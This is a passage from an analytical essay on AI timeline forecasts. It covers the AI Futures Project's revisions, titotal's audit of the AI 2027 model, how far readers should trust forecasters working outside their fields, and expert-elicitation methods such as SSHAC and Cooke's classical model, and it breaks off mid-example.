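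AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that The Guardian and others had made substantial errors when they reported that the group's dates had moved later. One error was to compare the most likely year from a 2025 forecast with the median from a 2026 forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. A reporter who compared the two would find a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed. The group's medians did get later during 2025, but by less than the headlines implied.

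The forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the central dates given by Lifland and colleagues spanned more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also left a 10% chance that an automated coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

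The move in November was the largest. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up (about 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

One of their responses was to keep the model and discard every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. This date is hard to interpret because the model had given a result like METR's a probability of under 4%. The model may therefore be wrong, and the few runs that matched may be wrong too. The group seems to share this worry. It looked for flaws in the model, reached no strong conclusions, and also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent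 trend in AI's research judgement gave a date in the second half of 2027, and extending the productivity gains reported by AI company staff gave mid-2028.

All of this depends heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if other companies' models are included. If AI's share is still 80%, a 1.4-fold acceleration implies that AI contributes a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, and the group's calculated five-month lead over AI 2027 would presumably shrink or disappear.

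Public evidence on uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to the people who use it, was already poor. The AI Futures Project told a reader of its first grading, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift." The evidence may get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

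Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report, given what the companies had already said about their own pace. On method, he argues that small changes in an accelerating trend can produce very different dates. The timelines model behind AI 2027 is a good example.

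### The accelerating curve

A supplement to AI 2027 explains why superhuman coders might arrive in 2027. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a model that simulated the arrival date many times with different assumptions. In 2025 titotal, the physicist who had investigated diamondoid bacteria, published a long audit of their model and its code. titotal claims no expertise in AI, but the code was only about 300 lines long.

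The simpler of its two methods uses METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, here at a success rate of 80%. This length starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double for the first time. In this method, a superhuman coder arrives when the length reaches a threshold, plus a short delay for its cost to fall. Jurkovic set the threshold at a month and a half of work, and Lifland set it at ten years. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and roughly 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

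If the first doubling takes a time T, then infinitely many doublings on the accelerating curve take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, task length becomes infinite after 45 months. The first n doublings take 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so most of the 45 months is spent on the early ones. The limit does not depend on the starting ability, and the table shows that the starting ability has little effect. The table uses 2,000 working hours per year and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

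| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to an infinite length | From 15 minutes to ten years of work | From 15 nanoseconds to ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary exponential) | Never | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% (the model's value) | 45 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead delays the forecast by more than 13 years under ordinary exponential growth, but by only eight months at the model's setting. Someone tried this in the actual simulation, which varies the first doubling time and adds a speed-up from AI research. The median moved to 2035, presumably because of the runs with slower curves, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

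The 10% therefore matters far more than the measurement of AI's abilities in 2025. Yet the original model fixed it at 10% in every accelerating run, with no allowance for uncertainty, and the caption on a graph the group shared gave the figure as 15%.

titotal accepted that a curve that goes to infinity can still be a good approximation over a short period, so the disagreement was about the evidence for this particular curve. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They also pointed out that task lengths had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with every seven months since 2019. titotal replied that AI learns from examples, which are scarcer for long tasks, and that a recent speed-up could equally be a one-off gain or a move to a faster ordinary exponential.

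Lifland and Jurkovic also misinterpreted the shrinking delay between when companies finish a model and when they release it, which they took as a sign of acceleration. If the older models were ready well before their release dates, the real intervals between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looked.

titotal also ran the model's research speed-up backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was at least 60% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3% to 30%. And METR's record had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost equally good. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite task length and the other gives a few months. The data could not settle which was right.

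The group's preferred method began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, with an assumed maximum score well above the best human's. But the simulation never used the curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates for when AI would match the best human score. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the numbers in the supplement, but still thought readers would be misled.

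### What the group changed

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, and he and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their work. They dropped the argument about release delays and agreed that the graph they had been sharing did not represent the model. These errors had remained after feedback from more than 100 people. titotal found them through skill in testing numerical models, which neither AI researchers nor forecasters necessarily have.

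The mistaken graph also affects the later grading, because the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. At the end of 2025, the length of coding tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the model that produces a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace expected from the curve on the graph.

Lifland's revised model varied the 10% between runs and gave dates that were generally a year or two later. It also allowed growth to start out exponential and begin accelerating later, which titotal thought was no better justified. The group has since replaced the model. Its August 2026 version relies most on how much AI speeds up programmers, and a simplified form is easy to check. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup, and that the gain above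 normal speed doubled every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving May 2028. This curve never becomes infinite, but its inputs are still uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo still disagreed with titotal about how the model should be used. Lifland and Kokotajlo maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, called their forecast the best available, and challenged critics to produce a better one. titotal declined to offer a rival and said people should choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. One reader objected that even this requires some idea of which futures are likely. Another suggested using many simple models, including some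 in which progress stalls, and giving this one very little weight. That seems the best use of a model whose main parameter nobody had measured, though it doesn't settle how to weight the others.

### The complaint about citations

Another reader accused AI 2027 of repeatedly misrepresenting the papers it cites and examined one case in detail. The scenario describes iterated distillation and amplification, a training method in which an AI spends extra effort to produce better answers and then learns to produce them quickly. According to the scenario, self-improvement of this kind for general intelligence "had seen minor successes before" 2027, a claim it links to the paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

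That paper tests the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program breaks each problem into parts. The paper states that the experiments don't show whether people could do this for interesting real-world tasks, and it leaves a convincing demonstration to future work. So the complaint is right about this citation. The paper is a reasonable source for the idea, but it doesn't report even a minor success in general intelligence.

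A commenter answered that no paper from 2027 exists yet, and that the group was probably referring to a better version of this one. That fairly defends the prediction, but not the statement about the past. One bad citation doesn't establish a habit, and the reader left the rest of the case to a longer review. The underlying question is whether success on problems with clear answers carries over to work that is harder to judge. It is still open because much of METR's evidence about Anthropic, as Lorica notes, also comes from such problems.

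### Limits of scoring a scenario

The graded predictions concern AI abilities, computing power, money, security and politics. None concerns how fast robots can build factories, because AI 2027 does not reach that stage until 2028. If the scenario ran at 75% of its written pace throughout, its million robots a month would arrive in early 2030 and its satellites in about 2038. But a pace measured on software is a poor guide to mines and launchers, which have their own delays.

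Expressing errors as a pace also makes some failures hard to see. A late event lowers the pace, and the forecaster can stretch the remaining dates to fit. An event that never happens has no pace, so someone has to judge whether events are behind the scenario's schedule or have departed from the scenario. So far, forecasters have made that judgment about their own scenarios.

A deliberate slowdown would create a similar problem. Until August 2026, some members of the group forecast what would actually happen, while others assumed that nobody would slow AI down. The group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments intervene, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the forecast dates were right.

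A correct date would be weak evidence for the model behind it. titotal drew several curves through METR's early data. A plain exponential, continuing at the pace of 2024–25, reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027, while the accelerating curve with Jurkovic's settings reaches it in mid-2026. If superhuman coders appear in 2027, the plain exponential will have been more accurate than the accelerating curve, although AI 2027 will have had the right year. Forecasters need measurements at many points along the way to tell the curves apart, but the AI Futures Project expects task lengths to become harder to measure as AI improves.

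## How far missing specialists should lower trust

Nobody can yet score AI 2027's claims about robot factories, engineered disease and machinery in space. Readers who can't check the claims themselves have to decide how far to trust authors who have not worked in those fields. It is a mistake either to ignore that lack of experience or to dismiss everything the authors say because of it.

### Epistemic trespassing

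*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) makes the best-known argument for lower trust. An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they lack competence. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effect.

Ballantyne thinks expertise requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it requires expertise in several fields. For example, explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Forecasting a robot economy requires at least machine learning, manufacturing and economics.

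Ballantyne argues that people who realise they lack relevant evidence or skills have reason to be less confident in their answer, because they have learned something about how they reached it. This doesn't show that the answer is wrong. People who judge questions outside their expertise often don't realise what they lack, because recognising a bad answer takes largely the same knowledge as giving a good one.

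Kokotajlo's forum comments about taking Mercury apart fit this description well, because he overlooked waste heat and misremembered the doubling time in the paper he relied on.

A trespasser can defend a confident opinion by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to add. Some people argue this about AI when they say that a superintelligence would get round any obstacle engineers know about. It may get round obstacles that come from habit or a shortage of workers, but not those that come from physics, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the field. A trespasser can also argue that their own evidence settles the matter, but Ballantyne points out that if it did, people would have little left to dispute.

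The defence that best fits the AI Futures Project is that its authors' forecasting skills carry over to new subjects. Ballantyne doubts that skills usually carry over to distant subjects. He describes a study in which historians and high school students tried to use inconsistent documents to explain a battle of the American Revolution. Historians of other subjects did better than the students but worse than specialists in American history. Forecasting may carry over better, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were about as accurate as experts working in their own fields. But the tournament's questions covered a few years of ordinary change, and a self-expanding robot industry would be very different.

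Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field or to give confident answers only to the part of the question within their own. He counts conditional statements as staying within one's field. For example, an AI researcher can say without trespassing that if factories can double every year, a superintelligence could direct a million new robots a month by some date. A story can rarely keep such a claim conditional, because its narrator has to report that the factories were built.

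### Judging experts from outside

Readers have a similar problem, because working out which expert to believe seems to require the expertise they lack. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use. The table applies them to AI 2027.

| Evidence | Claims about AI research | Claims about factories, disease and space |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on both sides | Long public exchanges, including titotal's audit | Fewer exchanges, many of them between outsiders |
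| Agreement from other experts | Dozens of technical reviewers | No reviewer identified as working in these fields |
| Appraisals and credentials | Work at OpenAI, high rank in forecasting contests | Computer hardware only |
| Interests and biases | Reputations that depend partly on fast AI progress | The same |
| Track record | Progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace | Nothing to score before 2028 |

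Novices have trouble judging arguments because only insiders can tell whether many of the premises are true. They can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that this test needs care because a polished debater can seem better informed than a hesitant one who knows more.

The number of people who agree can also mislead. If X already believes a claim, Y's agreement adds support only to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

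P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is false)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim about robot factories and thinks the authors are twice as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. The authors' claim raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If a hundred AI researchers would accept whatever the authors say about factories, their agreement leaves the figure at 67%. If an independent engineer who endorses 80% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones also endorsed this one, the odds would rise to 8 to 1, or 89%.

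Bias is often easier for a novice to detect. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole research community is harder to detect, because members confirm one another's views. This is a concern for scenario projects that share authors and reviewers.

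Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only astronomers can now predict whether Santa Fe will have an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check the prediction. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario passed a similar test, which is a good reason to listen to him about AI. It is a much weaker reason to trust him about factories, because that again assumes his skill carries over to another field.

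### The case for judging the reasons

The opposing view is that a claim should be judged by the reasons for it, whoever makes it. The Mercury plan also supports this view, since the most complete analysis of its heat problem came from a blogger with no stated credentials, and no planetary scientist has yet provided one.

People also dispute who decides where a field ends. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises this question and describes Ballantyne's essay as basically an argument for staying in one's intellectual lane. That is a little unfair, since Ballantyne accepts people investigating other fields and objects only to their confidence when they do. But the question matters for superintelligence, which doesn't belong to any one field. An engineer who says what a superintelligence could never build is also making a judgement that requires someone else's expertise.

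Specialists may also be too attached to how people have done things so far. A hardware engineer commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that robotics will keep advancing one prototype at a time, and that nobody can double the capacity of the chipmaker TSMC next year. He is probably right about next year, but the industrial boom in the AI 2027 scenario comes after superintelligence, and his experience is with factories that people designed and ran.

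Judging the reasons has a limit, however, because readers can check every step of an argument without noticing what it leaves out. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that America builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The arithmetic is correct, but Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the comparison naive and says it trivialises the conversion. He gives no figures, and he is a cognitive scientist, so like Kokotajlo and colleagues he is not a manufacturing specialist.

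A production engineer would ask where the parts come from. If each robot had thirty motorised joints, building 100,000 robots a month would take three million precision motors and gearboxes, which a car assembly plant doesn't make. The original calculation gives a reader no reason to think of gearboxes. The engineer might also point out facts that support the claim, such as that a humanoid contains far less metal than a car.

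Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their trespassing more often than most philosophers think, but only if they also know whom to defer to and take specialists' opinions very seriously. Ballantyne holds a fairly similar view. He suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they should never do it alone. If a colleague from the other field tests an answer and finds it sound, the outsider has some justification for trespassing, though the outsider may struggle to tell whether that colleague is typical of the field. The hardware engineer made a similar suggestion to the AI Futures Project when he urged it to work with someone who had a couple of decades of experience like his.

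### Why detail is persuasive

A missing specialist is easy to overlook in a well-told story. Adding an event to a scenario can never make it more probable:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often judge a specific outcome to be more probable than a general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In experiments published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students a description of a woman named Linda that made her sound like a feminist. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. When another group had to bet on one of the two, 56% still chose the worse bet.

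People who know a subject well can still judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung or another condition. On average, 91% ranked a combination such as shortness of breath and partial paralysis above partial paralysis alone. Nearly all confirmed that they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean the patient had no other symptoms. An epidemiologist who reads a scenario may therefore spot a medical mistake and still find the story as a whole too believable.

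The experiment closest to scenario forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's (geometric means of 0.47% and 0.14%), although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

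Tversky and Kahneman attribute the result to the causal link between the two events. An invasion would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and people's estimates of both happening drift towards that higher probability. The attack in AI 2027 could have the same effect on readers. "AI kills most people in 2030" is more probable than "AI kills most people in 2030 with a dozen quiet infections and a chemical trigger", but the second version sounds as if someone has worked out how to do it. Most readers will probably picture the spray without asking how it reaches people indoors.

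Scenarios can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman accept that they can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A reader who could not think of any way for AI to cause extinction can reasonably raise their estimate of the risk after reading about a plausible one. But they would be wrong to think that detailed story more likely than AI causing extinction in general.

Rewording the question can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, that share fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when respondents also had to estimate how many men were over 55. Readers of a scenario could likewise ask in how many of 100 futures each event happens.

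### What critics and defenders say

Marcus cites the Linda experiment in his own criticism of AI 2027. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he argues that the scenario uses narrative techniques in place of forecasting. For example, readers who might expect to learn how a new AI works learn instead that the President has seen it in a briefing. Marcus also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis on AI 2027's prediction that systems would have "a PhD-level knowledge of every field" by the end of 2025. Davis often gets the sense that people who say such things don't know what expert knowledge is in any field, except possibly computer science.

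Marcus then overcorrects. He supposes that the scenario needs eight unlikely steps, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about 1 in 26 billion. He calls the 5% generous but doesn't derive it, and he treats the steps as independent "for simplicity" even though each would make later ones easier. If each step had a 50% chance given the steps before it, the scenario's chance would be 0.4%, and at 80% per step it would be 17%. One of the steps he doubted, AI agents that truly advance AI research, has gone better than he expected, judging by METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work.

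*The AI 2027 Scenario*, a January 2026 post on the blog Neurologica, makes the same logical point more modestly, judging the story unlikely as a whole but each of its basic elements plausible.

Others complain that AI 2027 never went through peer review. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog said that lay people have no clear way to tell whom to believe. According to this reader, the economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI 2027 should have been submitted to a journal, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public debate is the peer review. Kokotajlo replied that his top priority is being correct, that prestige isn't his comparative advantage, and that prestigious researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also say the risks are real. Hinton and Bengio are authorities on machine learning, so their support isn't expert backing for the scenario's claims about factories or disease.

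Journal review would help only if the editor found a referee for each field. The Mercury paper appeared in a refereed journal, *Acta Astronautica*, even though waste heat makes its schedule impossible. titotal's audit was probably more thorough than most referees' reports, but it covered only the timelines model.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) presumes that safety researchers are sincere and argues that the public doubts it because they sound too calm. Credentials play no part in his explanation. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, Wennerberg thought Hubinger sounded as though he might be sharing a fun fact. He contrasts this with protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, whose sincerity nobody questions. He also detects some enjoyment of the apocalypse in the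 scenarios, for example in the end-of-the-world party in AI 2040.

How calm or frightened forecasters seem may well explain why people disbelieve their warnings, but it is little reason to disbelieve them, since a calm person and a frightened one can be equally wrong about a technical question such as bearings. Kokotajlo complained that some critics accuse him of panicking and others of not panicking enough.

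In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends the warnings about AI's direction but is less sure about their speed and scale. He thinks AI may automate AI research, become superintelligent and transform society, but that this could happen more slowly, less evenly or less completely than AI 2027 predicts. He is sympathetic to scepticism about speed, partly because extraordinary events are rare, but thinks the best sceptical arguments don't weaken the claim about direction. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so he thinks governments and others should plan for the possibility that the fast forecasts are right.

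Specialists' objections to the industrial claims mostly concern how long the projects would take, rather than whether they are possible. Waste heat would make the work on Mercury take centuries instead of decades, and slow suppliers would delay the robots without stopping them. But speed matters a great deal to AI 2027, in which governments have only months to react. For the biological attack, the question is whether an infection can reach almost everyone unnoticed at all, and a longer schedule might not change the answer.

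### How readers react to credentials

No experiment seems to have tested how people's trust in the same claim about extinction from AI changes with the author's credentials. Research on other subjects is only indirect evidence of how much a missing specialist lowers trust in a scenario.

The nearest test is probably *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a survey experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025). They showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group saw no message. On a scale from −100 to 100, positive messages raised people's views by about 20 points whoever delivered them. Negative messages lowered people's views by 28 points when they came from a scientist and 30 when they came from a journalist. The messenger made a clear difference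 to only one of the many outcomes measured, interest in an AI-enabled fridge. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority behind them.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. Over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, and the messages were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. The messages were written to include two expert sources and an expert quotation, so the label may have had little effect because the text already sounded expert. AI 2027's footnotes and research supplements could likewise make its authorship matter less to readers.

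Labels seem to affect how people rate an argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people rated the same text as less persuasive when they thought the expert who wrote it was an AI rather than a human. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels about authorship biased people's judgements of fallacious arguments, even among people who knew AI well. Expertise in AI may not impress the public much, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general.

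A text's subject seems to matter more than its style. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human terms had a negligible immediate effect on readers, while material about AI's risks changed their views. This is mild evidence against Marcus, who counts anthropomorphic language among AI 2027's literary tricks, although the study did not test a whole story. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme, behind nearer harms such as lost jobs.

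Prior knowledge also affects how people respond to arguments about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of existential risk after a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but self-described experts did not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that short readings on AI safety did not significantly shift the beliefs of 111 AI experts. The readers most easily persuaded may therefore be the least able to notice that a forecast lacks an engineer's input.

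If these findings also apply to scenarios, missing specialists lower most readers' trust only a little, and the subject and perhaps the tone lower it more.

### How much trust readers should lose

The earlier example of the engineer gives a rough idea of how far to lower trust. The claim about factories has a probability of 67% if nobody asks an engineer, 89% if the engineer endorses it, and 33% if the engineer rejects it. A missing review is therefore not evidence against a claim in the way that a failed review is. But a reader who had assumed that an engineer had approved the factories should lower the probability from 89% to 67%, a drop of about a quarter.

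Probabilities along the chain multiply, so the probability of the whole scenario also falls by a quarter. If the reader had made the same assumption about the biological attack, it would fall to 0.75², or 56%, of its original value. The estimate for AI automating AI research would not change, because that claim is in the authors' own field.

These numbers are illustrative, and the right discount depends on the claim. It should be small where readers can repeat the whole calculation and have good reason to think that nothing important is missing, and large where the answer depends on facts that only people in the trade know, such as who makes the gearboxes and how quickly they could make more. A slightly larger discount is reasonable if the authors could easily have consulted a specialist and chose not to.

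Readers should also become less certain in both directions, because someone who doesn't know an industry may overlook a fast method as easily as an obstacle. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the robot economy to double in about a year, but Binder's solar design, if it works, would double its energy output in about two weeks.

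## Procedures that could validate such forecasts

Trusting a claim less because no engineer has reviewed it is only a stopgap. Having an engineer review it would be better, and other fields that deal with rare, damaging events have worked out how to organise such reviews. Validating a forecast means testing whether it deserves the trust that people place in it for a stated use. A company deciding how many chips to order next year needs a much narrower test than a government deciding whether to ban a technology.

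### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the methods people use to forecast AGI and concluded that the field is immature. It has only a handful of models, most built by a single person or team, while weather forecasting and macroeconomics have competing research groups and decades of practice in correcting their models. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score forecasts of when it will. Older predictions don't help much either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

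They also found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors or test how the results change with the assumptions. titotal's audit of the AI 2027 timelines model is an exception, but it happened only because one blogger took an interest.

Biological Anchors, a model by Ajeya Cotra, forecasts transformative AI partly from estimates of how much computing the human brain does, and those estimates span orders of magnitude. If the computing power used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, each tenfold difference in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date by ln 10 / ln 4.5 years, or about 18 months. Two people whose brain estimates differ by four orders of magnitude will get dates about six years apart, even if they agree on everything else.

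Some of the measurements also involve conflicts of interest. Todd and many others used a mathematics test called FrontierMath to score their forecasts. OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score.

Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to rebuild the influential models and vary each assumption in turn, to see which ones the forecast dates depend on. Adversarial teams would look for circumstances in which a forecast fails. Tournaments would score forecasts of events 6 to 24 months away, and researchers would keep comparing the models with outcomes. The institutions doing this work should be independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast. There is some evidence that feedback helps. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023,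 Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores, and by the second year machine learning researchers were better calibrated, though superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Sarma and colleagues would widen the range of disciplines by bringing in econometricians, economists, cognitive scientists, historians of technology, specialists in organisations and researchers who study complex systems. Few of these people would know how long it takes to build a gearbox factory. The proposals would therefore test AI 2027's claims about AI research much better than its claims about industry or disease.

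Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the review, while the human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. The researchers disclose this, but it is in some tension with their advice on independence, because the models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The drafting is a reason to check the citations rather than to dismiss the review, since most of the findings rest on published work that readers can look up.

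### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, testing and combining specialists' quantitative judgements. American nuclear regulators needed one because two large studies in the 1980s produced significantly different estimates of the earthquake hazard at plants in the central and eastern United States. Data there are limited, so both studies relied heavily on judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. The committee reported in 1997, and the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) sets out the current version of the method.

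The method gives each participant a defined role. A proponent expert argues for and defends a particular model. A resource expert presents data impartially, including its flaws, and makes no recommendations. Evaluator experts question both, weigh all the available evidence and build the final model. Participants can change roles during a study but must announce it. According to the NRC, people who change roles have been willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and some have proposed that the study not use those models.

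The evaluators try to represent the full range of defensible interpretations, with a best estimate, a distribution around it, and upper and lower limits. They don't have to agree on a single number. If they consider a model indefensible, they must leave it out and explain why, rather than give it a token weight to seem inclusive.

A study can follow the method at any of four levels.

| Level | Evaluators | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
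|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | Two or more |
| 3 | A team of five or more for each main subject | Workshops | Four to seven |
| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, for each main subject, with a facilitator who combines their models | Workshops | Four to seven |

Cost rises most between levels 2 and 3. The NRC considers levels 3 and 4 about equally trustworthy. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it required the operators of every working American nuclear plant to reassess the plant's earthquake hazard, and they used level 3.

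Peer reviewers follow the study from start to finish. They read the plan, watch the evaluators at work and question the preliminary model while it can still be changed. At the end, they write a letter stating whether the team followed the method and justified its decisions. They don't have to agree with the result. The NRC does not accept a review held only at the end, because a serious omission discovered then could mean repeating almost the whole study.

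The guidelines also include steps to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Analysts present early results as multiples of a reference value, so evaluators can see which assumptions matter without seeing the hazard itself. Evaluators also avoid writing up their preliminary models in detail, because people are reluctant to change what they have worked hard to document. By contrast, reviewers of AI 2027 had the scenario's dates as an anchor from the first page.

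Kokotajlo and colleagues acted as both proponents and evaluators of their own scenario. Ngo's year as a paid critic of AI 2040 was closer to the NRC's kind of review, but he was only one person, and his field was also AI. In a SSHAC-style study of the robot economy, Binder might be the proponent of fast growth and Hotz the proponent of long delays. A chip factory manager could serve as a resource expert, and the evaluators would ideally never have published a timeline.

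The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has properly represented the defensible interpretations. Confidence comes from the quality of the process and the reviewers' endorsement. Seismologists can base their arguments on a catalogue of past earthquakes, but participants in a study of superintelligent industry would have seen nothing like it, so the study could follow every rule and still be wrong.

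### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that tests the experts themselves. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with test questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, middle and high value, and thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them.

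These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit:

C = P(χ²₃ > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in bin i, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared random variable with three degrees of freedom. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains that the score is a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities were accurate. It is roughly the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance.

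Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, so the sum is

2 × 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044

The table compares this expert with one whose shares are 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%.

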